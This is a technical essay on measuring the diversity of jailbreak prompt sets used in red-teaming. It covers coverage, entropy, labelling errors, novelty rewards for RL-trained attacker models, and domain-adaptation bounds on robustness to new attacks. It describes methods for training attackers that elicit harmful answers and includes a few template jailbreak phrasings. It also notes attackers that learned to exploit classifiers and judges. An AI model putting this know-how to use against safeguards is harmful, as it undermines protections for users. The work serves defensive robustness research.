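Coverage is the share of a list's entries that occur at least once in the set. Samvelyan and colleagues define it for a grid as the percentage of cells that are not empty. For a list with K entries, where n with subscript k is the number of prompts that use entry k,

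$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of entries with } n_k \geq 1}{K}$$

It runs from 0 to 1. A single prompt is enough to cover an entry, so coverage gives no information about balance. Entropy does. It uses each entry's share of all the labels, p with subscript k:

$$p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entries with no prompts contribute nothing to H. H is 0 if one tactic accounts for every label and reaches its maximum, the base-2 logarithm of K, if all entries are equally common. Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective number of tactics, which is easier to interpret. The Vendi score applies the same calculation to the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix.

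The third quantity is the average number of tactics per prompt. Coverage and entropy, by contrast, describe the set as a whole.

In this invented example, two sets each contain 100 prompts, and each prompt uses one of five tactics: role play, encoding, change of format, fictional purpose or irrelevant details. The even set has 20 prompts per tactic, while the skewed set has 80 role-play prompts and 5 for each of the other tactics.

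| | Even set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per tactic | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Coverage | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Entropy (maximum 2.32) | 2.32 | 1.12 |
| Effective number of tactics | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Tactics per prompt | 1 | 1 |

For the skewed set, the 80 role-play prompts contribute 0.8 × 0.322 = 0.26 to the entropy and each of the other four tactics contributes 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.22. The sets have equal coverage, but the skewed set has only as much entropy as a little over two evenly used tactics.

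Real red-teaming produces this kind of skew even when the search aims for variety. Deng and colleagues looked for the words most distinctive of successful prompts from RainbowPlus, a descendant of Rainbow Teaming that also rewrites prompts by risk category and attack style. The top ten included "historical", "historical figures", "prohibition" and "era", and they link most of them to a single style, historical scenarios. The successful attacks can rely mostly on one style even when the grid offers many. Developers should therefore compute entropy on the final training set, after removing failed attacks, rather than on the plan for generating it.

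Cell coverage does not show whether a set of prompts varies its tactics or its topics. On Rainbow Teaming's 100-cell grid, ten prompts that apply one attack style to ten topics cover 10% of the cells, and so do ten prompts that apply ten styles to one topic. Counting styles and topics separately would show the difference.

### How finely to divide the list

Nobody has settled how many jailbreak tactics exist, and published counts vary widely. WildTeaming started with 35 tactics and ended with 5,688. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) counts over 13,000 in the WildTeaming group's dataset. Wu and colleagues used six rewriting methods.

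The choice of list can change which set looks more diverse. The two sets have different entropies under the five-entry list, but the same entropy under some longer and shorter lists. Suppose someone splits role play into four kinds (pirates, grandmothers, villains and teachers) and each set divides its role-play prompts equally among them. The skewed set then has four groups of 20 prompts and four groups of 5. The even set has the same group sizes, because its 20 role-play prompts split into fives while its other four tactics keep 20 each. Both have an entropy of 2.72. If the list instead has only two entries, role play and everything else, the skewed set splits 80 to 20 and the even set 20 to 80, so both have an entropy of 0.72.

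WildTeaming's 35 seed tactics include separate entries for disguising a request as a conversation, a play script, JSON or CSV, which another researcher could easily count as a single change of format. Another entry is asking for something rare, which is closer to a topic than a tactic.

The automatic merging has problems too, because some clusters mix different tactics and a single tactic can be spread over several clusters. The cluster on commanding the model to behave harmfully includes one definition that amounts to a direct request for harmful content, which uses no tactic, and another about giving the model a role. Role play also has its own cluster, which includes threatening the model's existence.

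The totals for the two conversation logs suggest that one tactic is often split across several clusters. LMSYS-Chat-1M yielded 2,526 clusters and WildChat 3,903, but together they yielded 5,688, so they had only about 740 in common (assuming the merging worked the same way each time). The two groups of users may write jailbreaks differently, but overly narrow clusters seem the likelier explanation.

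Counts from an open-ended list also grow with the sample size. WildTeaming found 510 clusters in 666 prompts from DAN, a collection of jailbreak templates, and 5,688 in 16,854 prompts from ordinary conversations, which it presents as evidence that ordinary conversations contain a greater variety. But the second sample is about 25 times as large, and DAN yielded more than twice as many clusters per prompt. Comparing either totals or per-prompt rates fairly would require samples of equal size.

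### Errors in the labels

Labelling mistakes can make a set look more diverse than it is. Suppose all 100 prompts in a set use role play, and the labeller is right 80% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other four tactics. On average the labels come out as 80, 5, 5, 5 and 5, so a set with one tactic looks the same as the skewed set and appears to cover all five tactics. The same labeller would raise the measured entropy of the real skewed set from 1.12 to 1.63. Mistakes can also make a varied set look narrow, for example if the labeller files every fictional frame under role play.

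When a dataset is built by rewriting requests, one labelling mistake can be copied to many prompts. In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied 912 tactics from WildJailbreak to each of 125 harmful requests, making 114,000 prompts. Six language models voted on which of 14 kinds of cyberattack each request belonged to. Every prompt inherits the label of its original request, so one wrong majority vote mislabels 912 prompts.

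Tactics are probably harder to label than topics, because a prompt usually has one topic but may use half a dozen tactics with no clear boundaries between them. WildTeaming's instructions to GPT-4 include an example in which one short prompt receives five tactic labels. Three of them (role play as a research assistant, an appeal to the good of research, and a claim that the request meets ethical guidelines) could just as well count as one research pretext.

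Raw agreement also flatters the labels of a lopsided set. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. As *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak attacks, defenses and judges, explains, it is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for systematic disagreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_j a_j^2$$

The first term in the numerator is the observed agreement between labellers, and a_j is the share of all labels in category j. Suppose two people agree on 75% of the prompts in each invented set, with labels in the proportions shown in the table above. In the even set they would agree on 20% by chance, so kappa is 0.69. In the skewed set they would agree on 65% by chance, because both usually answer "role play", so kappa falls to 0.29.

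Researchers who generate prompts can label each one with the tactic they told the model to use. Samvelyan and colleagues choose the cell before writing the prompt partly because a classifier "can be inaccurate". But the model may not have followed the instruction. WildTeaming tells the model to use as many of the given tactics as possible when rewriting a prompt, but to skip any that conflict and add others if they help.

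Rainbow Teaming partially checks its risk category labels. Llama Guard counted an attack as successful only if the answer violated the risk category assigned to the prompt, and 95% of the prompts written against Llama 2-chat 7B met this standard. This supports the topic labels, but it doesn't show whether a prompt labeled as using misspellings contains any.

### Tactics missing from the list

If 10 of the 20 role-play prompts in the even set also put the request in the past tense, the table above does not change, because the list has no entry for past tense. If those 10 use the past tense instead of role-play, the labeller must either force them into an existing entry or leave them out, and coverage stays at five of five either way.

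An open-ended list like WildTeaming's can grow, but its sources leave gaps. The researchers used only single-turn conversations, so the list cannot include tactics that build up over several messages. They also kept only prompts that worked on Tulu2-7B, which excludes tactics that fail on that model but work on a stronger one, perhaps because only the stronger one can decode the request. They drew the list from these prompts, so the prompts necessarily cover all of it.

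Samvelyan and colleagues name the predefined categories of their fixed grid as a limitation and suggest that later versions could discover categories automatically. Deng and colleagues argue that such grids also leave out who is asking. They argue that the rewriting model draws tone, motive and situation from a persona all at once, so a persona is more than an extra column in the grid. With a stay-at-home mother as the persona, for example, terms such as "homemade" and "mom discreetly" became typical of successful prompts. Someone using a tactic list could label these prompts as role play or false pretext and miss most of what changed.

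This seriously limits forecasting, since new attacks are the least likely to be on anyone's list. Tactic coverage could still predict robustness to them if training on many known tactics carried over to unknown ones, but the count alone doesn't show that it does.

### Combinations and copies

Attackers combine tactics, but counts of single tactics don't show which ones appear together. Suppose two sets each contain 100 prompts, and every prompt uses two of the five tactics, so there are ten possible pairs. The first set has 10 prompts for each of the ten pairs. The second has 20 prompts for each of only five pairs, chosen so that every tactic belongs to two of them. Each tactic appears 40 times in both sets. The sets have the same coverage, entropy and tactics per prompt, but the second lacks half the pairs.

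Counting pairs of tactics is practical with five tactics, and even with 35, which make 595 pairs. But 5,688 clusters make about 16 million pairs. The 82,728 harmful jailbreaks in WildJailbreak would include only 1.7 million of these, or about 11%, even if every prompt used seven tactics and no pair occurred twice. The true share must be lower, since many of the prompts use fewer than seven.

Random drawing spreads the prompts widely over possible pairs, but real chatbot users combine tactics in a more patterned way. In the mined conversations, tactics from small clusters often appeared alongside a few dominant ones, such as fictional justifications. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* criticizes random combination for ignoring which earlier attacks succeeded. A training set built by random combination may therefore contain many combinations that nobody would use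 and few examples of the most effective ones.

Repetition is a simpler problem. One hundred copies of a single prompt that uses all five tactics would get full coverage and the maximum entropy of 2.32. The WildTeaming paper includes a similar case in its comparison of its own method with PAIR, in which one language model keeps revising an attack until it works, and AutoDAN, which evolves human-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. The figures below are for attacks on Vicuna 7B. The last column averages the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five distinct successful attacks in 30 tries, where "distinct" means an embedding similarity below 0.75.

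| Attack method | Tactic clusters found | Mean similarity of successful attacks | Average success at finding 1 to 5 distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 55 | 0.527 | 88.1% |
| PAIR | 27 | 0.530 | 59.5% |
| AutoDAN | 36 | 0.969 | 19.4% |

AutoDAN's attacks are nearly identical, and it almost never found a second distinct one. Yet it scored higher than PAIR on the number of tactics on all four models where the researchers ran both, probably because it starts from human-written jailbreaks, which tend to pack many tactics into one prompt. A developer who reported only the tactic count would rank AutoDAN's output as more diverse than PAIR's, while an embedding measure would show the repetition.

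## Novelty rewards and what they do to the measures

Researchers use wording and embedding measures both to score finished sets of prompts and to train the models that write them. During reinforcement learning, an attacking model becomes more likely to write prompts that earned high rewards. If the reward depends only on success, the attacker usually ends up repeating a few prompts. Several groups have therefore added a novelty reward, a bonus for prompts unlike the attacker's earlier ones, usually computed from self-BLEU and cosine similarity. This bonus raises the diversity scores but makes them weaker evidence of varied tactics, because an attacker can raise them by rewording its prompts.

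### Why training for success leads to repetition

Suppose an attacker has found three prompts that draw a harmful answer 90%, 85% and 80% of the time. If it uses them equally often, it succeeds 85% of the time, but if it uses only the first, it succeeds 90% of the time. The policy (the attacker's probability of writing each prompt) with the highest reward therefore has no variety. Even if the three prompts worked equally well, every mixture would earn the same reward, so nothing would push the attacker away from whichever prompt it favored early on. Training also strengthens only the prompts that the attacker tries, and the attacker tries its favorites most.

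Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) conjecture much the same explanation in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*. Their appendix shows nine prompts from an attacker they trained only for success against Dolly, an instruction-following model, and seven of the nine are the same question. They picked the examples by hand, so the examples illustrate the repetition but don't measure how often it occurs.

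The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the attacker as it was before reinforcement learning. With a weight β on the penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Here π_ref(x) is the probability that the reference model writes prompt x, and R(x) is the average reward for x. Hong and colleagues set β to 0.001. If the reference model is equally likely to write two prompts with rewards of 0.90 and 0.89, the best policy at that β writes the first about 22,000 (e^10) times as often. A much larger β would preserve variety but would also keep the attacker close to a model that may be bad at attacking. When they varied β, higher values gave more diversity and less success, and no value did well on both.

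Updating the target model while the attacker trains doesn't seem to prevent the loss of variety either. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), these updates delayed the loss, but the arms of the experiment had converged by iteration 24.

### The curiosity objective

Hong and colleagues borrowed their remedy from curiosity-driven exploration, a technique that rewards a learning system for reaching situations it has not met before. Their attacker starts from a text z, for example three ordinary instructions drawn at random from a dataset, and continues it with a prompt x. The target model replies with y. Training maximizes the average of

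$$R(y) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x|z) + \lambda_B B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x) + \lambda_C B_{\text{Cos}}(x)$$

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| R(y) | Probability, according to a classifier, that the answer is toxic | 1 |
| D_KL | How far the attacker has moved from the reference model, a pretrained GPT-2 | 0.001 |
| −log π(x\|z) | Entropy bonus, larger for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write | 0.01 |
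| B_SelfBLEU | Minus the prompt's overlap in wording with all earlier prompts | 1.0 |
| B_Cos | Minus the prompt's cosine similarity to all earlier prompts | 1.0 |

The entropy bonus counteracts the collapse onto one prompt. With these weights, if the two prompts in the previous example were equally novel, the best policy would write the better one only about 2.5 times as often as the other. But the bonus doesn't depend on what the attacker wrote earlier, so an attacker that always chose at random among the same fifty prompts would keep earning it. The two novelty rewards, however, compare each prompt with everything the attacker has written during training.

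In the experiments on instruction-following models, Hong and colleagues also subtracted a detector's estimate of the probability that the prompt was gibberish.

### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

The four role-play prompts of set A show how the novelty rewards respond to repetition. Suppose the attacker has already written the grandmother, teacher and villain prompts, and now writes "Pretend you are a pirate explaining [request]". The example uses self-BLEU on single words and the average cosine similarity to earlier prompts. (Because the published B_Cos is a sum, it would soon swamp every other term. But the paper's study of the weights describes both novelty rewards as bounded between 0 and 1, so the code probably averages.)

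| Prompt | Earlier prompts | Self-BLEU | Average cosine similarity | Novelty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate prompt, first time | 3 | 0.14 | 0.41 | −0.56 |
| Same prompt, second time | 4 | 1 | 0.56 | −1.56 |
| Same prompt, third time | 5 | 1 | 0.65 | −1.65 |
| Same prompt, eleventh time | 13 | 1 | 0.86 | −1.86 |
| Reworded pirate prompt, after one use of the original | 4 | 0.14 | 0.54 | −0.68 |

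The novelty reward is always negative here, so a "bonus" means a smaller penalty. The self-BLEU part reaches its minimum at the first repeat, while the cosine part keeps falling as copies accumulate. If the pirate prompt gets 0.9 for success, its total reward falls from 0.34 the first time to −0.66 the second. A new prompt with a novelty reward of −0.56 would then score higher than the repeat even if it failed. Hong and colleagues list the need to tune the weights as a limitation, since novelty can otherwise dominate and the right values may depend on the model and task.

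The last row uses the prompt "Answer how any old buccaneer would: [request]", which has the same tactic and persona as the original pirate prompt. Its invented vector, (0.96, 0, 0.28), is close to the original's (1, 0, 0). Its novelty reward is only 0.12 lower than the original's, while the exact repeat's is 1.00 lower. An embedding model that placed the two prompts closer together would lower the reward a little further, but the part of the reward based on wording would stay the same.

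### What the curiosity attackers found

Hong and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, as the attacker. They compared it with an attacker trained only for success, one rewarded for drawing varied answers from the target, and two that relied on prompting without reinforcement learning. To keep sample size from distorting the diversity scores, they repeatedly drew 100 prompts from those that exceeded a given toxicity threshold and averaged the results.

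In the first task, the attacker added a few words to the start of a film review so that another GPT-2 would continue it with toxic text. The curiosity attacker succeeded about as often as the other reinforcement learning methods, and its prompts were more diverse by both self-BLEU and embedding distance. Against the instruction-following models GPT2-alpaca and Dolly, it also succeeded more often than the other methods. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helps in this setting because successful prompts are harder to find. Rewarding varied answers didn't have the same effect, because the attacker could keep reusing prompts as long as the answers differed.

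They also tested the bonuses separately. The entropy bonus alone raised embedding diversity slightly but did not improve self-BLEU diversity. The self-BLEU bonus improved both scores, and all three bonuses together gave the highest diversity without reducing success. Making the attacker's sampling more random also helped, but much less.

One of the study's targets, Llama 2 7B Chat, was safety-trained, and its developers had reported no toxic answers from it on a standard set of prompts. The curiosity attacker found 196 prompts whose answers a classifier labeled toxic. If the attacker wrote about 40,000 prompts, as in the other instruction-following experiments, that is roughly one in 200.

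These 196 prompts are probably not jailbreaks in the usual sense. The four examples in the main text ask for nothing harmful. One is "What is the most important thing a child can do for a parent?" The model replied politely that a child cannot do anything for a parent, and the classifier gave the reply an 85% probability of being toxic. Another reply, which denied that college football is a real activity, scored 51%. The attacker seems to have found prompts that confuse the target or the classifier, without defeating any refusal. In a small pilot, 16 people wrote 100 prompts intended to draw toxic answers from the same model, and none of the answers scored above 50%. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign of the strength of automated red-teaming. But people trying to elicit hateful text are unlikely to ask about college football, so the difference may reflect the classifier's behavior more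 than the strength of the automated method.

Hong and colleagues did not train any target model on the prompts they found, so their results concern the attacker, not the robustness that training on those prompts might produce.

### When the measure is also the reward

The diversity results are partly built in, because Hong and colleagues rewarded the attacker for low self-BLEU and low cosine similarity, then scored it on self-BLEU and embedding distance. The training increased diversity on these measures without reducing attack success, which is a real achievement because the other methods gave up much of one to get the other. But the scores don't show that the attacker learned more tactics.

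The examples from the attack on Dolly are ambiguous on this point. The nine prompts from the curiosity-trained attacker all differ, unlike those from the attacker trained for success, but six open with "Create" or "Perform" and at least five are about sex. Hong and colleagues also noticed that the attacker sometimes wrote incomplete sentences, because Dolly tended to continue them instead of treating them as instructions. A set of unfinished sentences on many subjects would score well on diversity of wording and meaning, even though every prompt used the same technique.

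*Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two measures as a reward in a different way. Its attacker, one of those that Kwon and colleagues compared, writes a group of prompts for one harmful request, and each prompt gets a bonus based on its rank within the group on the average of the two measures. Prompts that stray from the request get no reward, so the attacker can't raise its reward by changing the subject, but it can still do so by rewording.

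They then scored diversity by textual and semantic similarity, and their attacker ranked first. Against GPT-3.5, for example, it scored 0.978 and the best competitor scored 0.907. The diversity reward cannot fully explain this lead, because a second version with the same reward scored only 0.869, lower than two of the competitors. This version had skipped an initial round of fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples derived from WildTeaming's jailbreaks.

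### A separate score for style

Researchers at OpenAI tried to separate the variety of an attack's topic from that of its style. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, started by collecting varied goals. A language model read requests that human red-teamers had written and turned each into an instruction for the attacker and a specific question for a judge, such as whether an answer explains in detail how to do [request]. The attacker then learned to write attacks for each goal, with a reward that multiplies four numbers:

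$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

Success is the average of a moderation classifier's score and the judge's probability that the answer meets the goal. The example term rewards the first attack on each goal for resembling a plain sample attack, which keeps attacks on different goals different from each other. The attacker then writes four more attacks on the same goal, and the diversity term for each is 1 minus its similarity to the most similar earlier attack. The length term discourages long prompts, because Beutel and colleagues found that the attacker could easily increase diversity by adding arbitrary text. Because the terms are multiplied, a new prompt that never succeeds gets little reward. When terms are added, as in the pirate example, such a prompt can get more reward than a successful repeat.

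The diversity term can use ordinary embeddings or a version that tries to isolate style. The second version finds the directions in which the embeddings of the goals lie and removes the part of each attack's embedding that points along them. Suppose the goals differ only in the first coordinate, and two attacks have the vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Their cosine similarity is −0.28, so they look very different. Without the first coordinate, both become (0, 0.6, 0) and their similarity is 1, so they would count as the same attack aimed at two topics. The remaining embedding includes everything about the prompt that lies outside the goal directions, not only its style.

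Beutel and colleagues trained attackers against GPT-4 Turbo three times per method and tested them on 654 new goals, with ten attacks per goal. A higher diversity score means more varied attacks, and the scores cover both failed and successful attacks.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no reinforcement learning | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
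| Trained for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Goals and example term, one attack at a time | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Five attacks in a row, ordinary embeddings | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Five attacks in a row, style embeddings | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The curiosity attacker scored about four times as high on both kinds of diversity as the attacker trained only for success, but lower than all of OpenAI's own methods. Beutel and colleagues remark that its diversity seemed high by their metrics, yet its attacks looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". Calling its diversity high is generous, since it ranked second from last on both measures. The uniformity matters more here, because it means a fourfold gain in score produced little visible variety. That observation rests on their own reading of sample attacks, though, not on ratings by independent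 readers.

They also changed the curiosity method to compare each prompt only with those from the last ten batches, whereas the original compares it with the whole history. An old prompt could therefore count as novel again once it was no longer in those batches. The baseline's success rate also varied widely, with a spread of 0.42 around the mean of 0.69, so three runs give only a rough idea of how the method performs.

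The two diversity columns rank the six methods almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. They differ only in how they order the two methods that write five attacks in a row, each of which scores higher than the other on the measure that matches its own reward. The overall agreement doesn't validate either measure, because both are computed from the same embeddings.

The varied goals also had less effect than planned. When Beutel and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge found that the answer met the specific goal, the success rate fell to 0.15 for the attacker that wrote one attack at a time and to 0.03 for those that wrote five. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the moderation classifier and ignored the goal.

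A second experiment, on instructions hidden in web pages or tool outputs, shows more clearly that a diversity measure can fail to detect repetition. All four attackers scored between 0.20 and 0.23 on overall diversity. In the sample attacks, the one-at-a-time attacker wrote mostly the same text at every step for a given goal, while the attacker rewarded for style changed its text. Yet the first scored 0.21 and the second 0.20. This is probably because the score compares attacks on different goals at the same step, so repetition within a goal doesn't lower it. The style scores ranked the two correctly (0.56 and 0.62), but the gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

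### Rewarding named categories

Wang, Xue and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from their objection that attacks with distant embeddings can still be of the same kind. A reward based on distance gives the attacker no information about which styles or harms it has neglected, so they dropped distance from the reward. Their method draws a cell from their grid of risk categories and attack styles, tells the attacker to write a prompt for that cell, and pays

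$$r(c, s, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\,p(c \mid x, y) \times p(s \mid x) \times r(x, y)\,\right]$$

The first factor is the judge's probability that the exchange belongs to risk category c, the second is the probability that the prompt has style s, and the third is the harmfulness of the answer. Suppose the cell is fraud by role play. A prompt that scores 0.8 for fraud, 0.7 for role play and 0.9 for harmfulness gets a reward of 0.50. If its role-play score were only 0.1, the reward would be 0.07. Rewording a prompt increases the reward only if it raises at least one of the three scores. The reward contains no term for diversity. The variety comes from drawing different cells, splitting the styles among four attackers, and storing successful prompts separately for each cell.

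The next table adds two more targets, and the attacker's coverage before reinforcement learning, to the figures already given for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, before reinforcement learning | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Then trained for success only | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Then trained as a GFlowNet, with embedding diversity | 74% | 75% | 80% |
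| Fine-tuned to follow a named cell, no reinforcement learning | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Trained with the category reward | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Training the attacker for success reduced coverage on all three targets, by as much as 11 points. Rewarding it for distance with the GFlowNet increased coverage, but no more than plain fine-tuning did when each training example named the cell, or category, to write for.

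GPT-4.1 labeled styles for both the reward and the final score, so the attacker could have learned that judge's quirks. To check, Wang, Xue and colleagues had an unrelated model relabel the styles and recomputed a score that adds up the harmfulness of the best prompt in each cell. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 102.2 to 96.2 for the category reward, from 80.2 to 71.7 for the GFlowNet, and from 64.2 to 55.4 for the success-only attacker. The category reward had the smallest drop on this target, and the order stayed the same on all three targets.

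The comparison leaves out the curiosity method and gives the attackers' grid scores without their embedding spread, so the results cannot show how often the two kinds of measure disagree. One of the 11 styles, "Straightforward Request", is not a tactic. An attacker rewarded for filling a particular grid will also naturally do well on that grid. The paper leaves the effect of a different list of styles to future work.

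### Checking measures against human judgment

A proper test of the measures would ask people which prompts differ in tactic and compare their answers with the scores. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran such a test for mathematical reasoning in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* Seventeen annotators judged whether two correct solutions to the same problem used the same approach. Two people labeled each of the 80 pairs and agreed on 80% of them, although agreement was 91% in algebra and 67% in geometry and in counting and probability.

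Distances based on word pairs and on embeddings disagreed with the human labels in both directions, and Lee and colleagues found two causes. First, solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, because they restate the conditions and format the answer alike. The median problem had a word overlap of about 61%, and the measures were much worse at telling approaches apart on problems with more overlap. Second, small changes in phrasing or notation were enough to push two solutions with the same approach further apart than two with different approaches.

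A language-model judge, which matched the human labels 85% of the time, sorted larger samples of solutions by approach. Lee and colleagues then checked whether each measure gave the higher score to the set with more approaches. The measures did well when one set had a single approach and the other had two, but much worse at telling two approaches from three, or three from four. If the same holds for jailbreaks, embedding spread could identify a collection built on one template, but it would be a poor guide to which of two already varied collections contains more tactics, which is the question developers are more likely to face.

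Lee and colleagues also trained models with diversity rewards. Before training, 16 correct solutions from the smaller of their two models covered 2.30 approaches on average. Reinforcement learning for correctness alone reduced this to 1.79, and adding a reward for varied wording reduced it to 1.52, even though the wording score rose during training. Between an early and a late checkpoint, 80.6% of the rise in the wording score came from solutions that shared an approach. The attacker in the pirate example could likewise earn a novelty reward by changing its wording but not its approach. An embedding reward did slightly better than correctness alone on the smaller model (1.85) but worse on the larger one.

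Rewarding distinct approaches directly, with a language model as judge, also failed. The number of approaches fell by 18% according to the judge used in training and by 38% according to a judge that played no part in it. Wang, Xue and colleagues tested for this problem and did not find it. Their reward depends on whether a prompt fits a category chosen in advance, whereas this one depended on the judge's count of approaches in a group of solutions, which may be easier to exploit. Mathematical solutions also share far more text than jailbreaks need to, so the size of these effects may not apply to jailbreaks. Developers who build a training set with any of these rewards would be safer scoring it with a different measure and a different judge.

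## Why a diverse training set can still be far from a new attack

Even a diversity measure that rewording could not inflate would describe only the training set. Resistance to a new attack also depends on how close that attack is to the set, and a widely spread set can still be far from it.

### Six prompts on a line

In this simplified example, every prompt has a position on a line, with similar prompts close together. I assume that a trained model refuses a new attack more reliably the closer the attack is to the nearest training prompt. The table compares three invented training sets of six prompts each.

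| Set | Positions | Mean pairwise distance | Nearest-neighbor distance | Gap to an attack at 5 | Gap to an attack at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumped | 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 6.00 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Even | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 4.67 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Paired | 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10 | 5.33 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the clumped set, nine of the fifteen pairs are 10 apart and the other six are 0 apart, so the mean pairwise distance is 90/15, or 6.0. That is the largest mean of the three sets, but the clumped set is the worst preparation for an attack at 5. No arrangement of six prompts between 0 and 10 has a mean pairwise distance above 6.0, so a developer who picked prompts to maximize that distance would end up with the clumped set.

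Nearest-neighbor distance correctly ranks the even set above the clumped one, but it gives the paired set a 0 even though that set has prompts at the attack's exact position. All three sets are equally far from the attack at 20. Adding 100 to every position in the even set would leave both measures unchanged but put its nearest prompt 95 away from the attack at 5.

A wide spread of prompts still has some value. Prompts at 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 have a mean pairwise distance of 9.33, and each of the two attacks is within 1 of a prompt. But to choose these prompts, the developer would have to know that attacks can occur as far out as 20.

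### A bound for one training source

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) set out the standard theory of such gaps in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They asked when a classifier trained on one source of data, or domain, will do well on another. Here the classifier h is the model's choice between refusing and answering, S is the domain of the training prompts and T is the domain of the new attack. Both domains must include harmless prompts, or a model that refused everything would score perfectly. In the form that *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) restates, the result is

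$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + d(S,T) + \lambda$$

R_S(h) and R_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on the training domain S and the new domain T. The term d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family under study, between how often a pair disagrees on S and how often it disagrees on T. λ is the lowest combined error on both domains that any single classifier in the family can reach. If a classifier's error rate on the training domain is 5%, d is 0.30 and λ is 0.02, its error rate on the new domain is at most 37%. The formula has no term for the spread of the training set.

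The distance d depends on the family of classifiers, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out. Suppose the family has only two classifiers, which switch their answers at positions 3 and 7 and so disagree on everything in between. For an attack at 5, they disagree on all of the new domain, none of the clumped set and two of the six prompts in the even set, so d is 1 for the clumped set and 0.67 for the even one. Now suppose a classifier can switch anywhere. Two classifiers that switch at 4.5 and 5.5 disagree on the attack but on no prompt in either set, so d is 1 for both. The bound is then uninformative, since no error rate exceeds 1. This is probably the usual situation for large neural networks because they are so flexible.

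The term λ covers a different kind of failure. If λ is large, adaptation cannot succeed, according to *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). λ could be large if a new attack encodes requests so that the model can't tell harmful ones from harmless ones. Any rule that refused the attack would then also refuse harmless requests encoded the same way.

The theory fits language models only loosely. It covers classifiers with two possible outputs and a fixed correct label for each input, whereas a language model can partly comply or give a useless answer. It also averages errors over a fixed domain, but a real attacker keeps trying prompts until one works, so the new domain depends on the trained model. Measuring d also requires a sample of the new attack, which a developer doesn't have.

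### Several attack families in training

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues extended the theory to several training domains, which is closer to a collection of attack families. In *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019), they assume that the correct label of an input is the same in every domain. The error on an unseen domain U is then at most

$$R_U(h) \le \sum_i \pi_i R_i(h) + \gamma + \epsilon$$

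The sum is a weighted average of the errors on the training domains. The weights π describe the mixture of those domains closest to U, and γ is the distance from that mixture to U. The term ε is the largest distance between any two training domains.

Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, because the more domains a training set contains, the more likely it is that an unseen domain lies close to some mixture of them, which makes γ small. But ε can grow at the same time, because varied domains lie further apart. Suppose that three role-play families have ε = 0.1 and lie 0.5 from a new attack, while three unrelated families have ε = 0.4 and lie 0.1 from it. The two terms add up to 0.6 for the role-play families and 0.5 for the unrelated ones, so the unrelated families give the better guarantee. If they lay 0.3 from the attack, their total would be 0.7 and they would give the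 worse guarantee, despite still being closer. Albuquerque and colleagues propose training the model's internal representation so that the domains become hard to tell apart, which reduces ε without narrowing the data.

A mixture here means a collection that draws some prompts from one family and some from another. If half of a new set uses role play and half uses encoding, the set is a mixture of those two families and γ is 0. A set in which every prompt combines the two tactics, for example by asking a character to answer in code, is not a mixture, so γ may be large. On the line, no mixture of prompts at 0 and 10 contains a prompt at 5. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that training on each tactic separately prepares a model for the combination, although γ will be small if the classifiers in the classifier family can't separate the combined prompts from the others.

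The theory offers no reassurance about attacks like the one at 20. *Constrained Maximum Cross-Domain Likelihood for Domain Generalization* (2022) assumes that the unseen domain is a mixture of the training domains, and states that generalization cannot be guaranteed otherwise.

### A stronger attacker than the one in training

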